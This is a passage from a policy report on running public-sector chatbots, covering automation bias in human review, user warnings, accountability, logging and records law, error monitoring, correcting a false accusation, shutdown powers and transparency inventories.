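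The averages don't show the effect of wrong suggestions. The researchers had realistic wrong suggestions for 35 questions, most of them hard. Without help, caseworkers got 38% of these right. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, while a wrong one lowered it to about 20%, no better than guessing. On the hard questions, correct suggestions raised accuracy from 22% to 68%. On the easy ones, which at least 75% of the control group got right, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds, so caseworkers evidently gave up correct answers they would have reached on their own.

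A chatbot's value depends on what its users already know. Caseworkers who get 75% of easy questions right on their own can gain at most 25 percentage points from correct suggestions, but incorrect ones lower their accuracy by about 50. On those questions, the chatbot has to be right at least two-thirds of the time to avoid doing harm. On the full set of 35 questions, correct suggestions raised accuracy by 35 points and incorrect ones lowered it by 18, so a chatbot that was right only 40% of the time would still have helped.

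These results cast doubt on using caseworkers as a safety check. When the suggestion was wrong, about four in five of the caseworkers' answers were too. They also rejected many correct suggestions. If a chatbot were right on 90% of such questions and caseworkers responded in the same way, they would answer only about 68% correctly (0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 20%), so giving them the final say would make the answers worse.

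The caseworkers also couldn't tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy and its actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in how often they agreed with better and worse chatbots. The suggestions also saved almost no time, as the median time per question was 37 seconds with them and 38 without.

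The experiment probably understates what a well-equipped reviewer can do. The researchers asked participants not to use Google or other tools, so participants had no official page to check the suggestions against. They also chose the most plausible wrong suggestions, and only four of the 35 questions were easy. More than a third of participants failed an attention check, although excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

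In other respects, real work is harder than the experiment, in which caseworkers did not have to phrase a question for the chatbot or interpret a long reply. Nava, a company that builds a chatbot for caseworkers, helped with recruitment and employs one of the researchers. Its chatbot answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% of a subset that the researchers asked as open questions.

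### How widespread automation bias is

Other experiments suggest that the bias is real but varies widely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on an object identification task. On easy trials where an AI system gave wrong advice, an estimated 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public followed it, after allowing for differences such as age and trust in AI. Training for public service may have helped the cadets, but the academy also selects them carefully, and identifying an object is unlike applying benefit law.

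The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

The most hopeful evidence comes from the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which found nine studies with automation bias and four without. All four studies without the bias tested specialists on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result, and the few that tested specialists on realistic tasks found a much weaker bias. The count of nine is approximate because the survey's subtotals add up to ten.

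The food-assistance experiment is some evidence against this hopeful view, because its participants were caseworkers answering questions from their own field. But only 4% of them called the material very familiar, and they thought about half the questions reflected their daily work. The safest conclusion for an agency is that staff will catch errors on rules they apply every week but miss many on rules they seldom see, which are also the rules they most want a chatbot's help with.

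### The user as the last reviewer

Staff do not see most of the answers a public chatbot gives. A notice telling users to check the answer makes them the last reviewers, although they usually know the least about the rules. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research on whether people check these answers.

The review separates three effects a warning might have: the user may doubt the answer, check it, and then decide not to rely on it. One doesn't guarantee the next, because people can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. GDS's research on its redesigned warnings measured awareness, so it doesn't show that anyone opened a link.

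General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed. In a randomised trial with medical students, the standard notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not significantly change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another study, attacking the credibility of AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. A third experiment, with 400 people, found that a permanent disclaimer could reduce reliance on wrong answers but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

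More specific help worked better. Source citations made people rely less on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find errors in three kinds of task. Explanations by the model, however, made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong.

A childcare chatbot could apply this by replacing "answers may contain mistakes" with "this answer doesn't cover the income limit, which applies to each parent separately", and then showing the passage that states the limit. The agency would have to learn from its tests where the chatbot tends to fail, and keep the notice up to date. If the same warning appeared under every answer, people would probably stop reading it.

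A good model can't make up for a user who misunderstands it. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which 1,298 members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using its usual sources of information. An agency that tests only the chatbot's text will miss this drop in performance.

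The evidence has large gaps. Few of the studies tested a chatbot that an organisation offers in its own name, and none varied the subject to see whether people check more carefully when the stakes are higher. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts a warning usually promotes the chatbot too, which may cancel the warning's effect. For example, a user who has heard a minister praise GOV.UK Chat's testing has some reason not to check the links.

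### How a reviewer can make a bad system look safe

A rule that requires human review can do harm if reviewers miss most errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

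Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve every one. Letting people override an algorithm can add new errors, as when American judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Policies that call for meaningful human involvement don't define it.

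His second, political argument is that a promise of human review reassures people who would otherwise question the system, so an agency can adopt a tool it might not have been able to defend on its merits. Green's example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. He argues that if the score can't change a sentence, the court has no reason to allow it, and if it can, the court should have examined its quality more closely.

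A government could similarly defend a chatbot by saying that trained staff check its advice. This could be true even if the staff corrected only one in five of its wrong suggestions.

Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he wants the agency to justify using the system at all and to prove by experiment, before adopting it, that people can oversee it. The experiments would start with members of the public and then move to the staff who will do the work. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. The food-assistance experiment is close to the evidence he asks for, although an agency would need to repeat it with its own staff, rules and screens.

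One reply is that Green's evidence is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His evidence also largely concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can look up. He argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one, but this is much less true of a chatbot's statement about an earnings limit, which a reviewer with the right page can check in seconds. His argument still applies to omissions, since a reviewer has to know the rules to notice that a condition is missing.

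Public approval can also become a formality. Councillors who read a supplier's accuracy figures and vote yes would legitimise a bad chatbot, just as a nominal reviewer does. Green accepts that involving the public properly remains an open problem. His demand for evidence is stronger than his demand for public approval, because evidence would help even where the vote is a formality.

### Who takes the blame

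Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that after an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human often takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They misread the situation partly because the control room had no direct gauge for the water in a crucial tank. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging, but newspapers blamed human error.

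Elish sees the same pattern in the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software drove. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

A caseworker who passes on a chatbot's mistake is in a similar position. The draft British guidance described earlier would hold a civil servant responsible for such a mistake. This seems unreasonable, given that the caseworkers in Los Angeles couldn't tell a chatbot with 53% accuracy from a perfect one. Disciplining a caseworker also doesn't fix the chatbot, so her colleague may get the same wrong suggestion the next day.

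Green describes how convenient this can be for managers. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Elish accepts that blame doesn't always fall this way. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months tracing it before the public heard of the accidents. An agency can likewise record what the reviewer saw on screen and find the cause before it blames anyone.

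Removing all responsibility from reviewers would probably be a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other factors. A reviewer who is never held responsible for errors also has less reason to read carefully. A fair rule would hold her responsible for an error only if she could have seen it, had time to check it and had the power to stop it. Otherwise, the manager who designed the job should be responsible.

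### Making review work better

Showing the source is the best-supported remedy. People correct less when it takes extra effort, so the screen should show the official passage, with any related conditions, beside each claim instead of offering a link. It should leave out the model's explanation of its answer, because explanations made people trust wrong answers more. Gosciak and colleagues recommend word-for-word citations and are studying whether these improve caseworkers' accuracy, but they caution that busy staff may not read them.

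Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the chatbot's can also help, according to two studies Green cites. This forces them to think about the question before they see a fluent reply, but it takes longer. If each check took four minutes instead of three, the team of 10 in the earlier calculation would grow to 14.

Human review is also risky when the chatbot is more accurate than the reviewer. If the reviewer answers 49% of questions correctly, as the control group did, and the chatbot answers 90% correctly, they will disagree on at least 41% of the questions, and the reviewer will usually be wrong when they do. The reviewer should therefore check the official page whenever they disagree, rather than accept either answer by default. This check is too slow for questions about opening hours but worthwhile before an official approves a benefit claim.

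An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting wrong answers in the review queue. The software blocks these answers even if a reviewer approves them, so none reaches a user. The queue should also include answers known to be correct, because a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The food-assistance experiment used planted errors to measure their effect on caseworkers, but it didn't test whether planting errors makes reviewers more alert.

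Results from planted errors can support decisions about the team but not about individuals. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each case handles 3,000 a month. If 30 of those are planted errors and she catches 21, her measured rate is 70%, but her true rate could be between about 51% and 85%. Combining the results of ten such reviewers would give a team rate accurate to about five points. An agency that disciplined a reviewer over her monthly score could be punishing her for chance, and would create the kind of crumple zone that Elish describes.

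Reviewers also need enough time and the authority to refuse approval. A manager who raises the target from 20 cases an hour to 40 cuts each check to 90 seconds, which may leave time to read the answer but not the official page. Training can't make up for this. Green cites evidence that it reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Performance scores that give little weight to accuracy, as in the Canadian tax agency's call centres, can also encourage reviewers to rush.

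Some safeguards unintentionally discourage staff from disagreeing with an algorithm. In Allegheny County, staff who override the algorithm have to give a written reason and get a supervisor's approval. This may prevent careless overrides, and Green thinks researchers should test whether it works. But it also makes agreeing with the algorithm easier than overriding it. In high-stakes cases, an agency could ask for a short reason whether staff accept or reject the output, so that both take the same amount of work. A reviewer who finds a wrong visa deadline should also be able to stop the chatbot from giving that answer until a specialist has checked it. The reviewer shouldn't need permission from the manager whose targets depend on the chatbot's output.

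## Monitoring, correction and shutdown

A reviewer who stops a chatbot from giving out a wrong visa deadline protects the next person who asks, but people who already received that deadline may need help too. The agency can find them, and the cause of the mistake, only if it has kept the right records.

### What to record and for how long

| Record | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The question and any earlier messages | Whether the user left out a fact or the chatbot misread one |
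| The retrieved passages, as they read at the time | Whether the official page was wrong or the search missed the right page |
| The versions of the model, system prompt and index | Which change came just before the errors |
| Every guardrail decision | How many harmless questions the chatbot refused |
| The answer, with its links and warnings | What the user had reason to believe |

A link to the source page isn't enough, because a department may since have rewritten the page.

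GOV.UK Chat keeps each question, its answer and details of the model's responses for 12 months, according to DSIT. Only authorised members of its AI team can see them. If the chatbot keeps no record of the questions its personal-data check rejects, staff can't tell how many were harmless. It could record the time and reason for each rejection without keeping the question.

Croydon Council, in London, removes its AI assistant's transcripts after 28 days. Suppose a tax agency did the same, and a café owner asked its chatbot in November about a filing deadline, filed late in February and was fined in March. The agency would no longer have a record of what the chatbot told her. Agencies should keep answers about deadlines and eligibility at least until the time for an appeal has passed, but could delete answers about opening hours much sooner.

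Long retention raises privacy concerns because people tell chatbots about their health, debts and immigration status. According to DSIT's privacy notice for GOV.UK Chat, a conversation cleared from the phone stays on the servers for the full 12 months. The notice also says that the government will share data when the law requires, for example under a court order or to prevent fraud or other crime. These terms may deter someone whose visa has expired from asking the chatbot for help.

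Croydon anonymises its conversations, which protects users but stops the council from warning a particular person that an answer was wrong. GOV.UK Chat groups each user's conversations using a code linked to their sign-in, which should make it possible to correct an answer inside the app. A service without sign-in could give each conversation a random reference number, so that users could quote it in a complaint without the agency needing to store their names.

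People named in the logs have rights too. The nursery manager could ask the agency to erase a false accusation against her, but the agency might need the text as evidence. British data protection law also lets her ask the agency to restrict its use of data whose accuracy she disputes. The agency could then keep the conversation for the investigation and use it for nothing else.

### When a conversation is a public record

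Public bodies also have legal duties to keep records. In August 2026, the US government's acting chief records officer sent agencies the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (Fischer, 2026). Under this guidance, using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a federal record. A prompt or output probably becomes one when staff save it in an agency system and use it for official business, such as making a decision. Research results that nobody uses are probably not records. A routine log of employees' AI use becomes a record if the agency captures it for an investigation.

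The five common uses NARA lists, such as drafting documents and summarising meetings, are all suited to office staff, and it doesn't discuss chatbots for the public. Its criteria still suggest that many conversations with the public are records, because agencies control the chatbots and use them for official business. Agencies must also keep records in a way that protects the legal and financial rights of the people they affect. But each agency decides for itself, which leaves what FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* calls a "gray area".

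An agency may destroy a federal record only under a schedule that NARA has approved. "Transitory" records are those needed for less than 180 days and not needed to meet a financial or legal obligation. The agency can destroy them once it no longer needs them. An answer about opening hours might qualify, but an answer about a filing deadline probably would not, because a penalty may depend on it. The general schedules don't cover policy documents on the use of AI, so an agency should check its own schedules before deleting an old version of its content rules.

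Text that sits only on a supplier's platform does not necessarily count as "received" by the agency, so an agency that wants complete records should require in its contract that the supplier deliver the logs to the agency's own systems. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* recommends that agencies decide, based on risk, which outputs, prompts, inputs and sources to keep.

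### Four causes of decline

A chatbot can get worse even if nobody changes its software. The most common reason is probably that the law changes. When the minimum earnings for free childcare rise, every reference answer with the old figure becomes wrong, and tests that still use it will mark correct answers as errors. Staff should keep a list of the test questions that depend on each rule, then update the reference answers and rerun those questions on the day a new rule takes effect. They also need questions about earlier periods, because someone completing last year's form may need the old figure. Staff should also update and rerun the affected tests when a page's legal-status label changes, for instance after a court order.

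Editors also change official pages when the law has stayed the same. For example, they may split a page in two and separate the income limit from the other conditions. An agency could use the signal that updates the chatbot's index to also start a test. Software would repeat recent questions whose answers relied on the old page and show staff any answer whose meaning had changed.

A supplier's new model requires the fullest retest, so the agency should repeat the whole launch test with the old and new versions side by side. DSIT's record lists the exact version of Claude that GOV.UK Chat used, including its date, which makes an unannounced replacement less likely. GOV.UK Chat also uses the same family of models to route questions and check answers, so a new version could affect the guardrails as well as the wording. Suppose that, on 1,000 questions, the new model corrects 40 old errors and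 makes 30 new ones. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but specialists need to read all 30 new errors before the switch, because some may concern visa deadlines.

For high-impact uses in the United States, Vought requires monitoring that can detect changes to the system or its context after launch. Impact assessments must also provide for reassessment after a "significant modification", one that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. A small edit to a system prompt could meet that definition if it changed which users the chatbot sends to staff.

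Finally, users may start asking new questions, for instance after a budget or a flood. The old test questions can't reveal this, since the chatbot may still answer all of them well. Staff should compare the mix of subjects each week with the mix in the test set, and write reference answers for any subject that is growing. GOV.UK Chat had more than 7,800 users within weeks of its quiet release, and GDS found that demand was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits. Those subjects would deserve more than an equal share of the test questions.

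### A weekly check

Each week, the agency can draw 400 answers at random and have specialists mark them by the same standard as before launch. The result will vary by chance, so staff need a limit that separates ordinary variation from a likely fault. Suppose the normal error rate is 10%, roughly what GDS reported for GOV.UK Chat. The standard error, which measures the typical variation between samples, is:

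√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015

A limit three standard errors above normal is therefore 10% + 4.5% = 14.5%, or 58 errors, and the agency investigates if specialists find that many or more. With a steady 10% error rate, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in seven years. A limit of two standard errors, or 52 errors, would cause a false alarm once or twice a year.

The stricter limit is slow to catch small declines. If the true error rate rose to 20%, the first weekly sample would almost certainly reach 58 errors. If it rose only to 12%, a weekly sample would reach the limit less than 8% of the time, and the agency would wait about three months on average for an alarm. The agency should also pool the samples from the last 13 weeks. With 5,200 answers, the limit falls to about 11.2%, and if the true error rate stayed at 12% throughout that period, the pooled rate would exceed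 the limit about 95% of the time.

An unusually low error rate also deserves attention. Three standard errors below the normal rate is 5.5%, or 22 errors. If a sample has fewer errors than that, the chatbot may have improved, but staff should check whether it has refused more questions or the reviewers have stopped reading carefully.

When a sample reaches the upper limit, a second specialist should first re-mark some of the errors, in case a new reviewer is just stricter. Staff then sort the errors by subject, source page and software version. For example, a chatbot might get 80% of tax questions right and about 94% of all others. If the share of tax questions doubles from 30% to 60% before a filing deadline, the overall error rate rises from 10% to about 14.3%. That would set off the alarm in roughly half the weeks, even though accuracy has not fallen in any subject. Reverting to last month's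 model would not lower the error rate, but better tax answers or a link to the tax authority's helpline might help.

### Errors that need their own alarm

Suppose one week's sample has 39 errors, and one of them is a false statement that a named woman has a criminal conviction. That statement raises the error rate from 9.5% to 9.75%, which is still well below the limit, so the week would pass a check that only counts errors.

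One such error in the sample may mean there were many others. A chatbot that gives a million answers a month gives about 230,000 a week, so each sampled answer represents almost 600. If the sample contains one such error, the best estimate is therefore nearly 600 that week, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 3,200. A sample with none is only slightly reassuring, because there could still have been more than 1,700 that week.

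The agency should therefore write a short list of errors that trigger action after one confirmed case. The list might include a false accusation against a named person, a wrong emergency number, a leak of personal data and a wrong deadline that could make someone lose their legal status. Cases found through complaints and staff reports must trigger action, as well as those found in the weekly sample. Automated checks can help. GDS uses continuous monitoring to flag possible safety and quality problems for people to review.

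### Correcting a false accusation

In the invented case below, a council's chatbot has told parents that the manager of a local nursery has a conviction for neglect. One Monday morning a father confronts her about it, and she calls the council.

She has never used the chatbot and has no transcript or reference number, but the complaints process must still accept her report. The officer on duty records what the father told her, asks the chatbot about the nursery and gets the same accusation.

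Within the hour, the officer suspends all answers about people who work at nurseries. Parents who ask get a link to the official inspection reports. The technical team deletes any stored copies of the answer that the chatbot might reuse. It also stops automatic log deletion, which could destroy the evidence.

The team then looks for everyone who got the accusation. A search for the manager's name finds 12 conversations, and a search for the nursery finds three more in which the chatbot called her only "the manager". Staff see from the logs that all 15 answers drew on a report about a different woman with the same name. They now search for every answer that used the report, in case the chatbot has mixed up other people too.

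To correct the fault, they remove the report from the index and block any claim that links the manager to the conviction. Before they reopen the subject, they ask the chatbot about her in 100 different ways, with and without her name. If the accusation still appears, the model may be generating it without the report, and they have to keep the subject suspended.

Eleven of the 15 parents had signed in, so the council can send them a message through the app. The message says that the statement about the manager was false and that she has no such conviction. A vague notice that "some information has been updated" would leave them believing it. The council can't reach the other four, so it also puts a notice on the chatbot's page that doesn't name her. The council tells the manager how many people received the accusation and gives her a signed correction to show to other parents.

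The council can offer to make up her losses, regardless of what she could win in court. If two families had left because of the answer, it could pay the lost fees and the reasonable cost of a lawyer. An offer within weeks would help her more than a judgment in three years, and it would probably cost the council less.

When a wrong answer harms the user, the simplest remedy is often to waive a penalty. Suppose a tax authority's chatbot gave 300 people the wrong filing date and 80 of them were fined £100 each. Cancelling the fines would cost the authority £8,000. The authority should announce before anything goes wrong that it will cancel such fines. A date and reference number should be enough for a claim, because the authority can check the conversation in its own log, which would also make fraud difficult.

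Last, the council publishes an account of the incident that gives the dates, the number of people affected, the cause and the repair, but not the manager's name. New York's closing notice for its chatbot included no such account.

### Who may switch it off

Stopping the chatbot should be easier than restarting it. Any trained reviewer should be able to stop it from answering questions on a subject, and an officer on duty at any hour should be able to turn off the whole service without asking a manager. Only the named owner should be able to restart it, after seeing test results. Turning it off by mistake leaves people without a convenience for an hour or two, but waiting for permission could let the chatbot accuse someone else.

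According to GDS's published staff instructions, *Turning GOV.UK Chat off*, a member of staff needs two permissions to use the settings. Staff who can't grant these to themselves have to find a developer with wider rights. That could take hours on a Sunday night, so the agency should assign the permissions beforehand and hold at least one practice drill on a weekend.

American agencies have a duty, as well as the power, to stop using a high-impact AI system that isn't performing adequately, and Vought requires them to plan how they would do so. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. For a chatbot that submits applications, a sensible fail-safe would save each unfinished form and extend any deadline that passes during the outage.

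While the chatbot is off, its page should show the website's search box, links to the most-used forms, emergency numbers and the helpline. A bare error message would leave people worse off than if the chatbot had never existed. The helpline also needs spare staff. If the chatbot normally gives about 33,000 answers a day and one in ten of those questions becomes a ten-minute call, the calls will take 550 hours a day, or the work of about 73 people. This extra load is a good reason to suspend only the affected subject when the fault is clearly confined to it. If nobody knows the cause, or an attacker may have control of the system, the agency should turn off the whole chatbot.

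### Checks from outside

An agency that monitors itself can overlook or understate its own faults. Outside groups can correct this, but each sees only part of the service.

| Outside check | What it can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit office | Internal records and staff, with legal powers | Audits are infrequent |
| Published AI inventory | An agency's list of its AI uses | The agency writes the entries |
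| British transparency record | One tool's purpose, design and risks | The record can go out of date |
| Journalists | The live chatbot | They can't see the cause of an error |
| Researchers with test access | Thousands of repeated questions to a fixed version | The operator decides who gets in |

Auditors could examine the denominator behind New York's accuracy figure because they had the office's records. Canada's auditors tested Charlie with only six questions, so legal powers don't guarantee a thorough test.

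Researchers could do much of the work that auditors rarely have time for. An agency could give them a copy of the chatbot with the same model, instructions and pages, tell them when any of these change, and let them publish without its approval. Researchers could then tell whether an answer changed at random or because of a new policy, which reporters could not do with America.gov.

Some monitoring methods need no special access. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that saves successive versions of Australian agencies' AI statements and compares the text. The government's central register of these statements publishes no version history. Anyone could save and compare a chatbot's answers to a fixed set of questions in the same way.

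### How fully agencies comply

The United States requires most federal agencies to list their AI uses every year. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), also covers widely used commercial products and waivers from the safety practices. The 2025 inventory lists more than 3,600 uses from 41 agencies, including 445 high-impact ones, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lack some required information about risk measures.

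That figure is poor, but it measures missing information, and some agencies may have tested systems without reporting it. Agencies had also begun to publish their inventories before the April 2026 deadline for documenting the safety practices. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that around that date several agencies added detail, while some removed the high-impact label. Agencies also judged that 110 uses on the presumed high-impact list did not meet the definition. Many argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this is hard to determine and could become a loophole.

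The same problem appears in Brookings' comparison of 2024 and 2025. Agencies downgraded 32 uses that they had classed as affecting rights or safety, more than half of them because of the "principal basis" test. But 85% of the uses that Brookings could match kept a high-risk label. The counts are also less reliable than they look. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it changed what it reported. An earlier review by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that 15 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate inventories and only five had comprehensive ones.

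Even an incomplete inventory can be useful. Reporters learned from one that an Energy Department laboratory had been piloting Grok since June 2025 while its testing and impact assessment were still "in-progress" (FedScoop, *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI's Grok*). The health department named xAI as a supplier in one version of its inventory but not in another, and readers could notice the difference only because both versions were public.

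Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires much more information about each tool. The government published it in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments and many associated bodies in 2025. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) announced 36 new records, ten of them from local and devolved government. By April 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Departments met a target to publish records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025, but the target did not cover their associated bodies. ADM+S Centre's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* adds that many high-risk systems found by British civil-society groups are still missing.

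A published record may also be out of date. In June 2026, after GOV.UK Chat had opened to every user of the app, its record still described a four-week test with at most 2,000 people. Updating the record at each launch or change of model would take little effort.

Australia's rules are weaker. Since February 2025, most central government bodies have had to publish a statement on how they use and oversee AI. Six months later, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair found 110 statements, some of them voluntary, but none for 30 bodies that the policy may cover (*AI Transparency in Practice*, 2026). Fourteen statements did not mention human oversight, and seven of those came from bodies that use AI. Another 19 repeated or paraphrased the official standard without adding substance. The policy sets no consequence for bodies that ignore it, and Weatherall and colleagues doubt that a court would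 enforce it.

These studies measure whether agencies publish information about AI in general. They don't show how many public chatbots have proper logs or how quickly agencies correct errors. A useful inventory would list the date of each chatbot's last test, its error rate, the number of serious incidents and the name of the person who can switch it off.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Officials sometimes object that this information would make a chatbot easier to attack, and they have a point about some of it. An attacker who knows the exact model and system prompt can build a copy, practise on it unnoticed and send the real chatbot only the messages that work. The British science department is studying how to balance transparency against such cyber threats, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

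According to *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat*, GDS decided to publish the software's main logic but keep private the prompts and any configuration that could damage the government's reputation. The exemption for reputational damage is worryingly broad, because it would also cover a rule that favours ministers. The test should be whether publication would help someone cause harm.

Publishing an error rate or the number of people who received a wrong deadline doesn't help anyone break a filter. The agency can delay its account of a security fault until the fault is repaired, and leave the working attack out of the public version. Auditors and approved researchers should still get the full prompts and filter settings under a duty of confidentiality, so that somebody outside the agency can check what it withholds.
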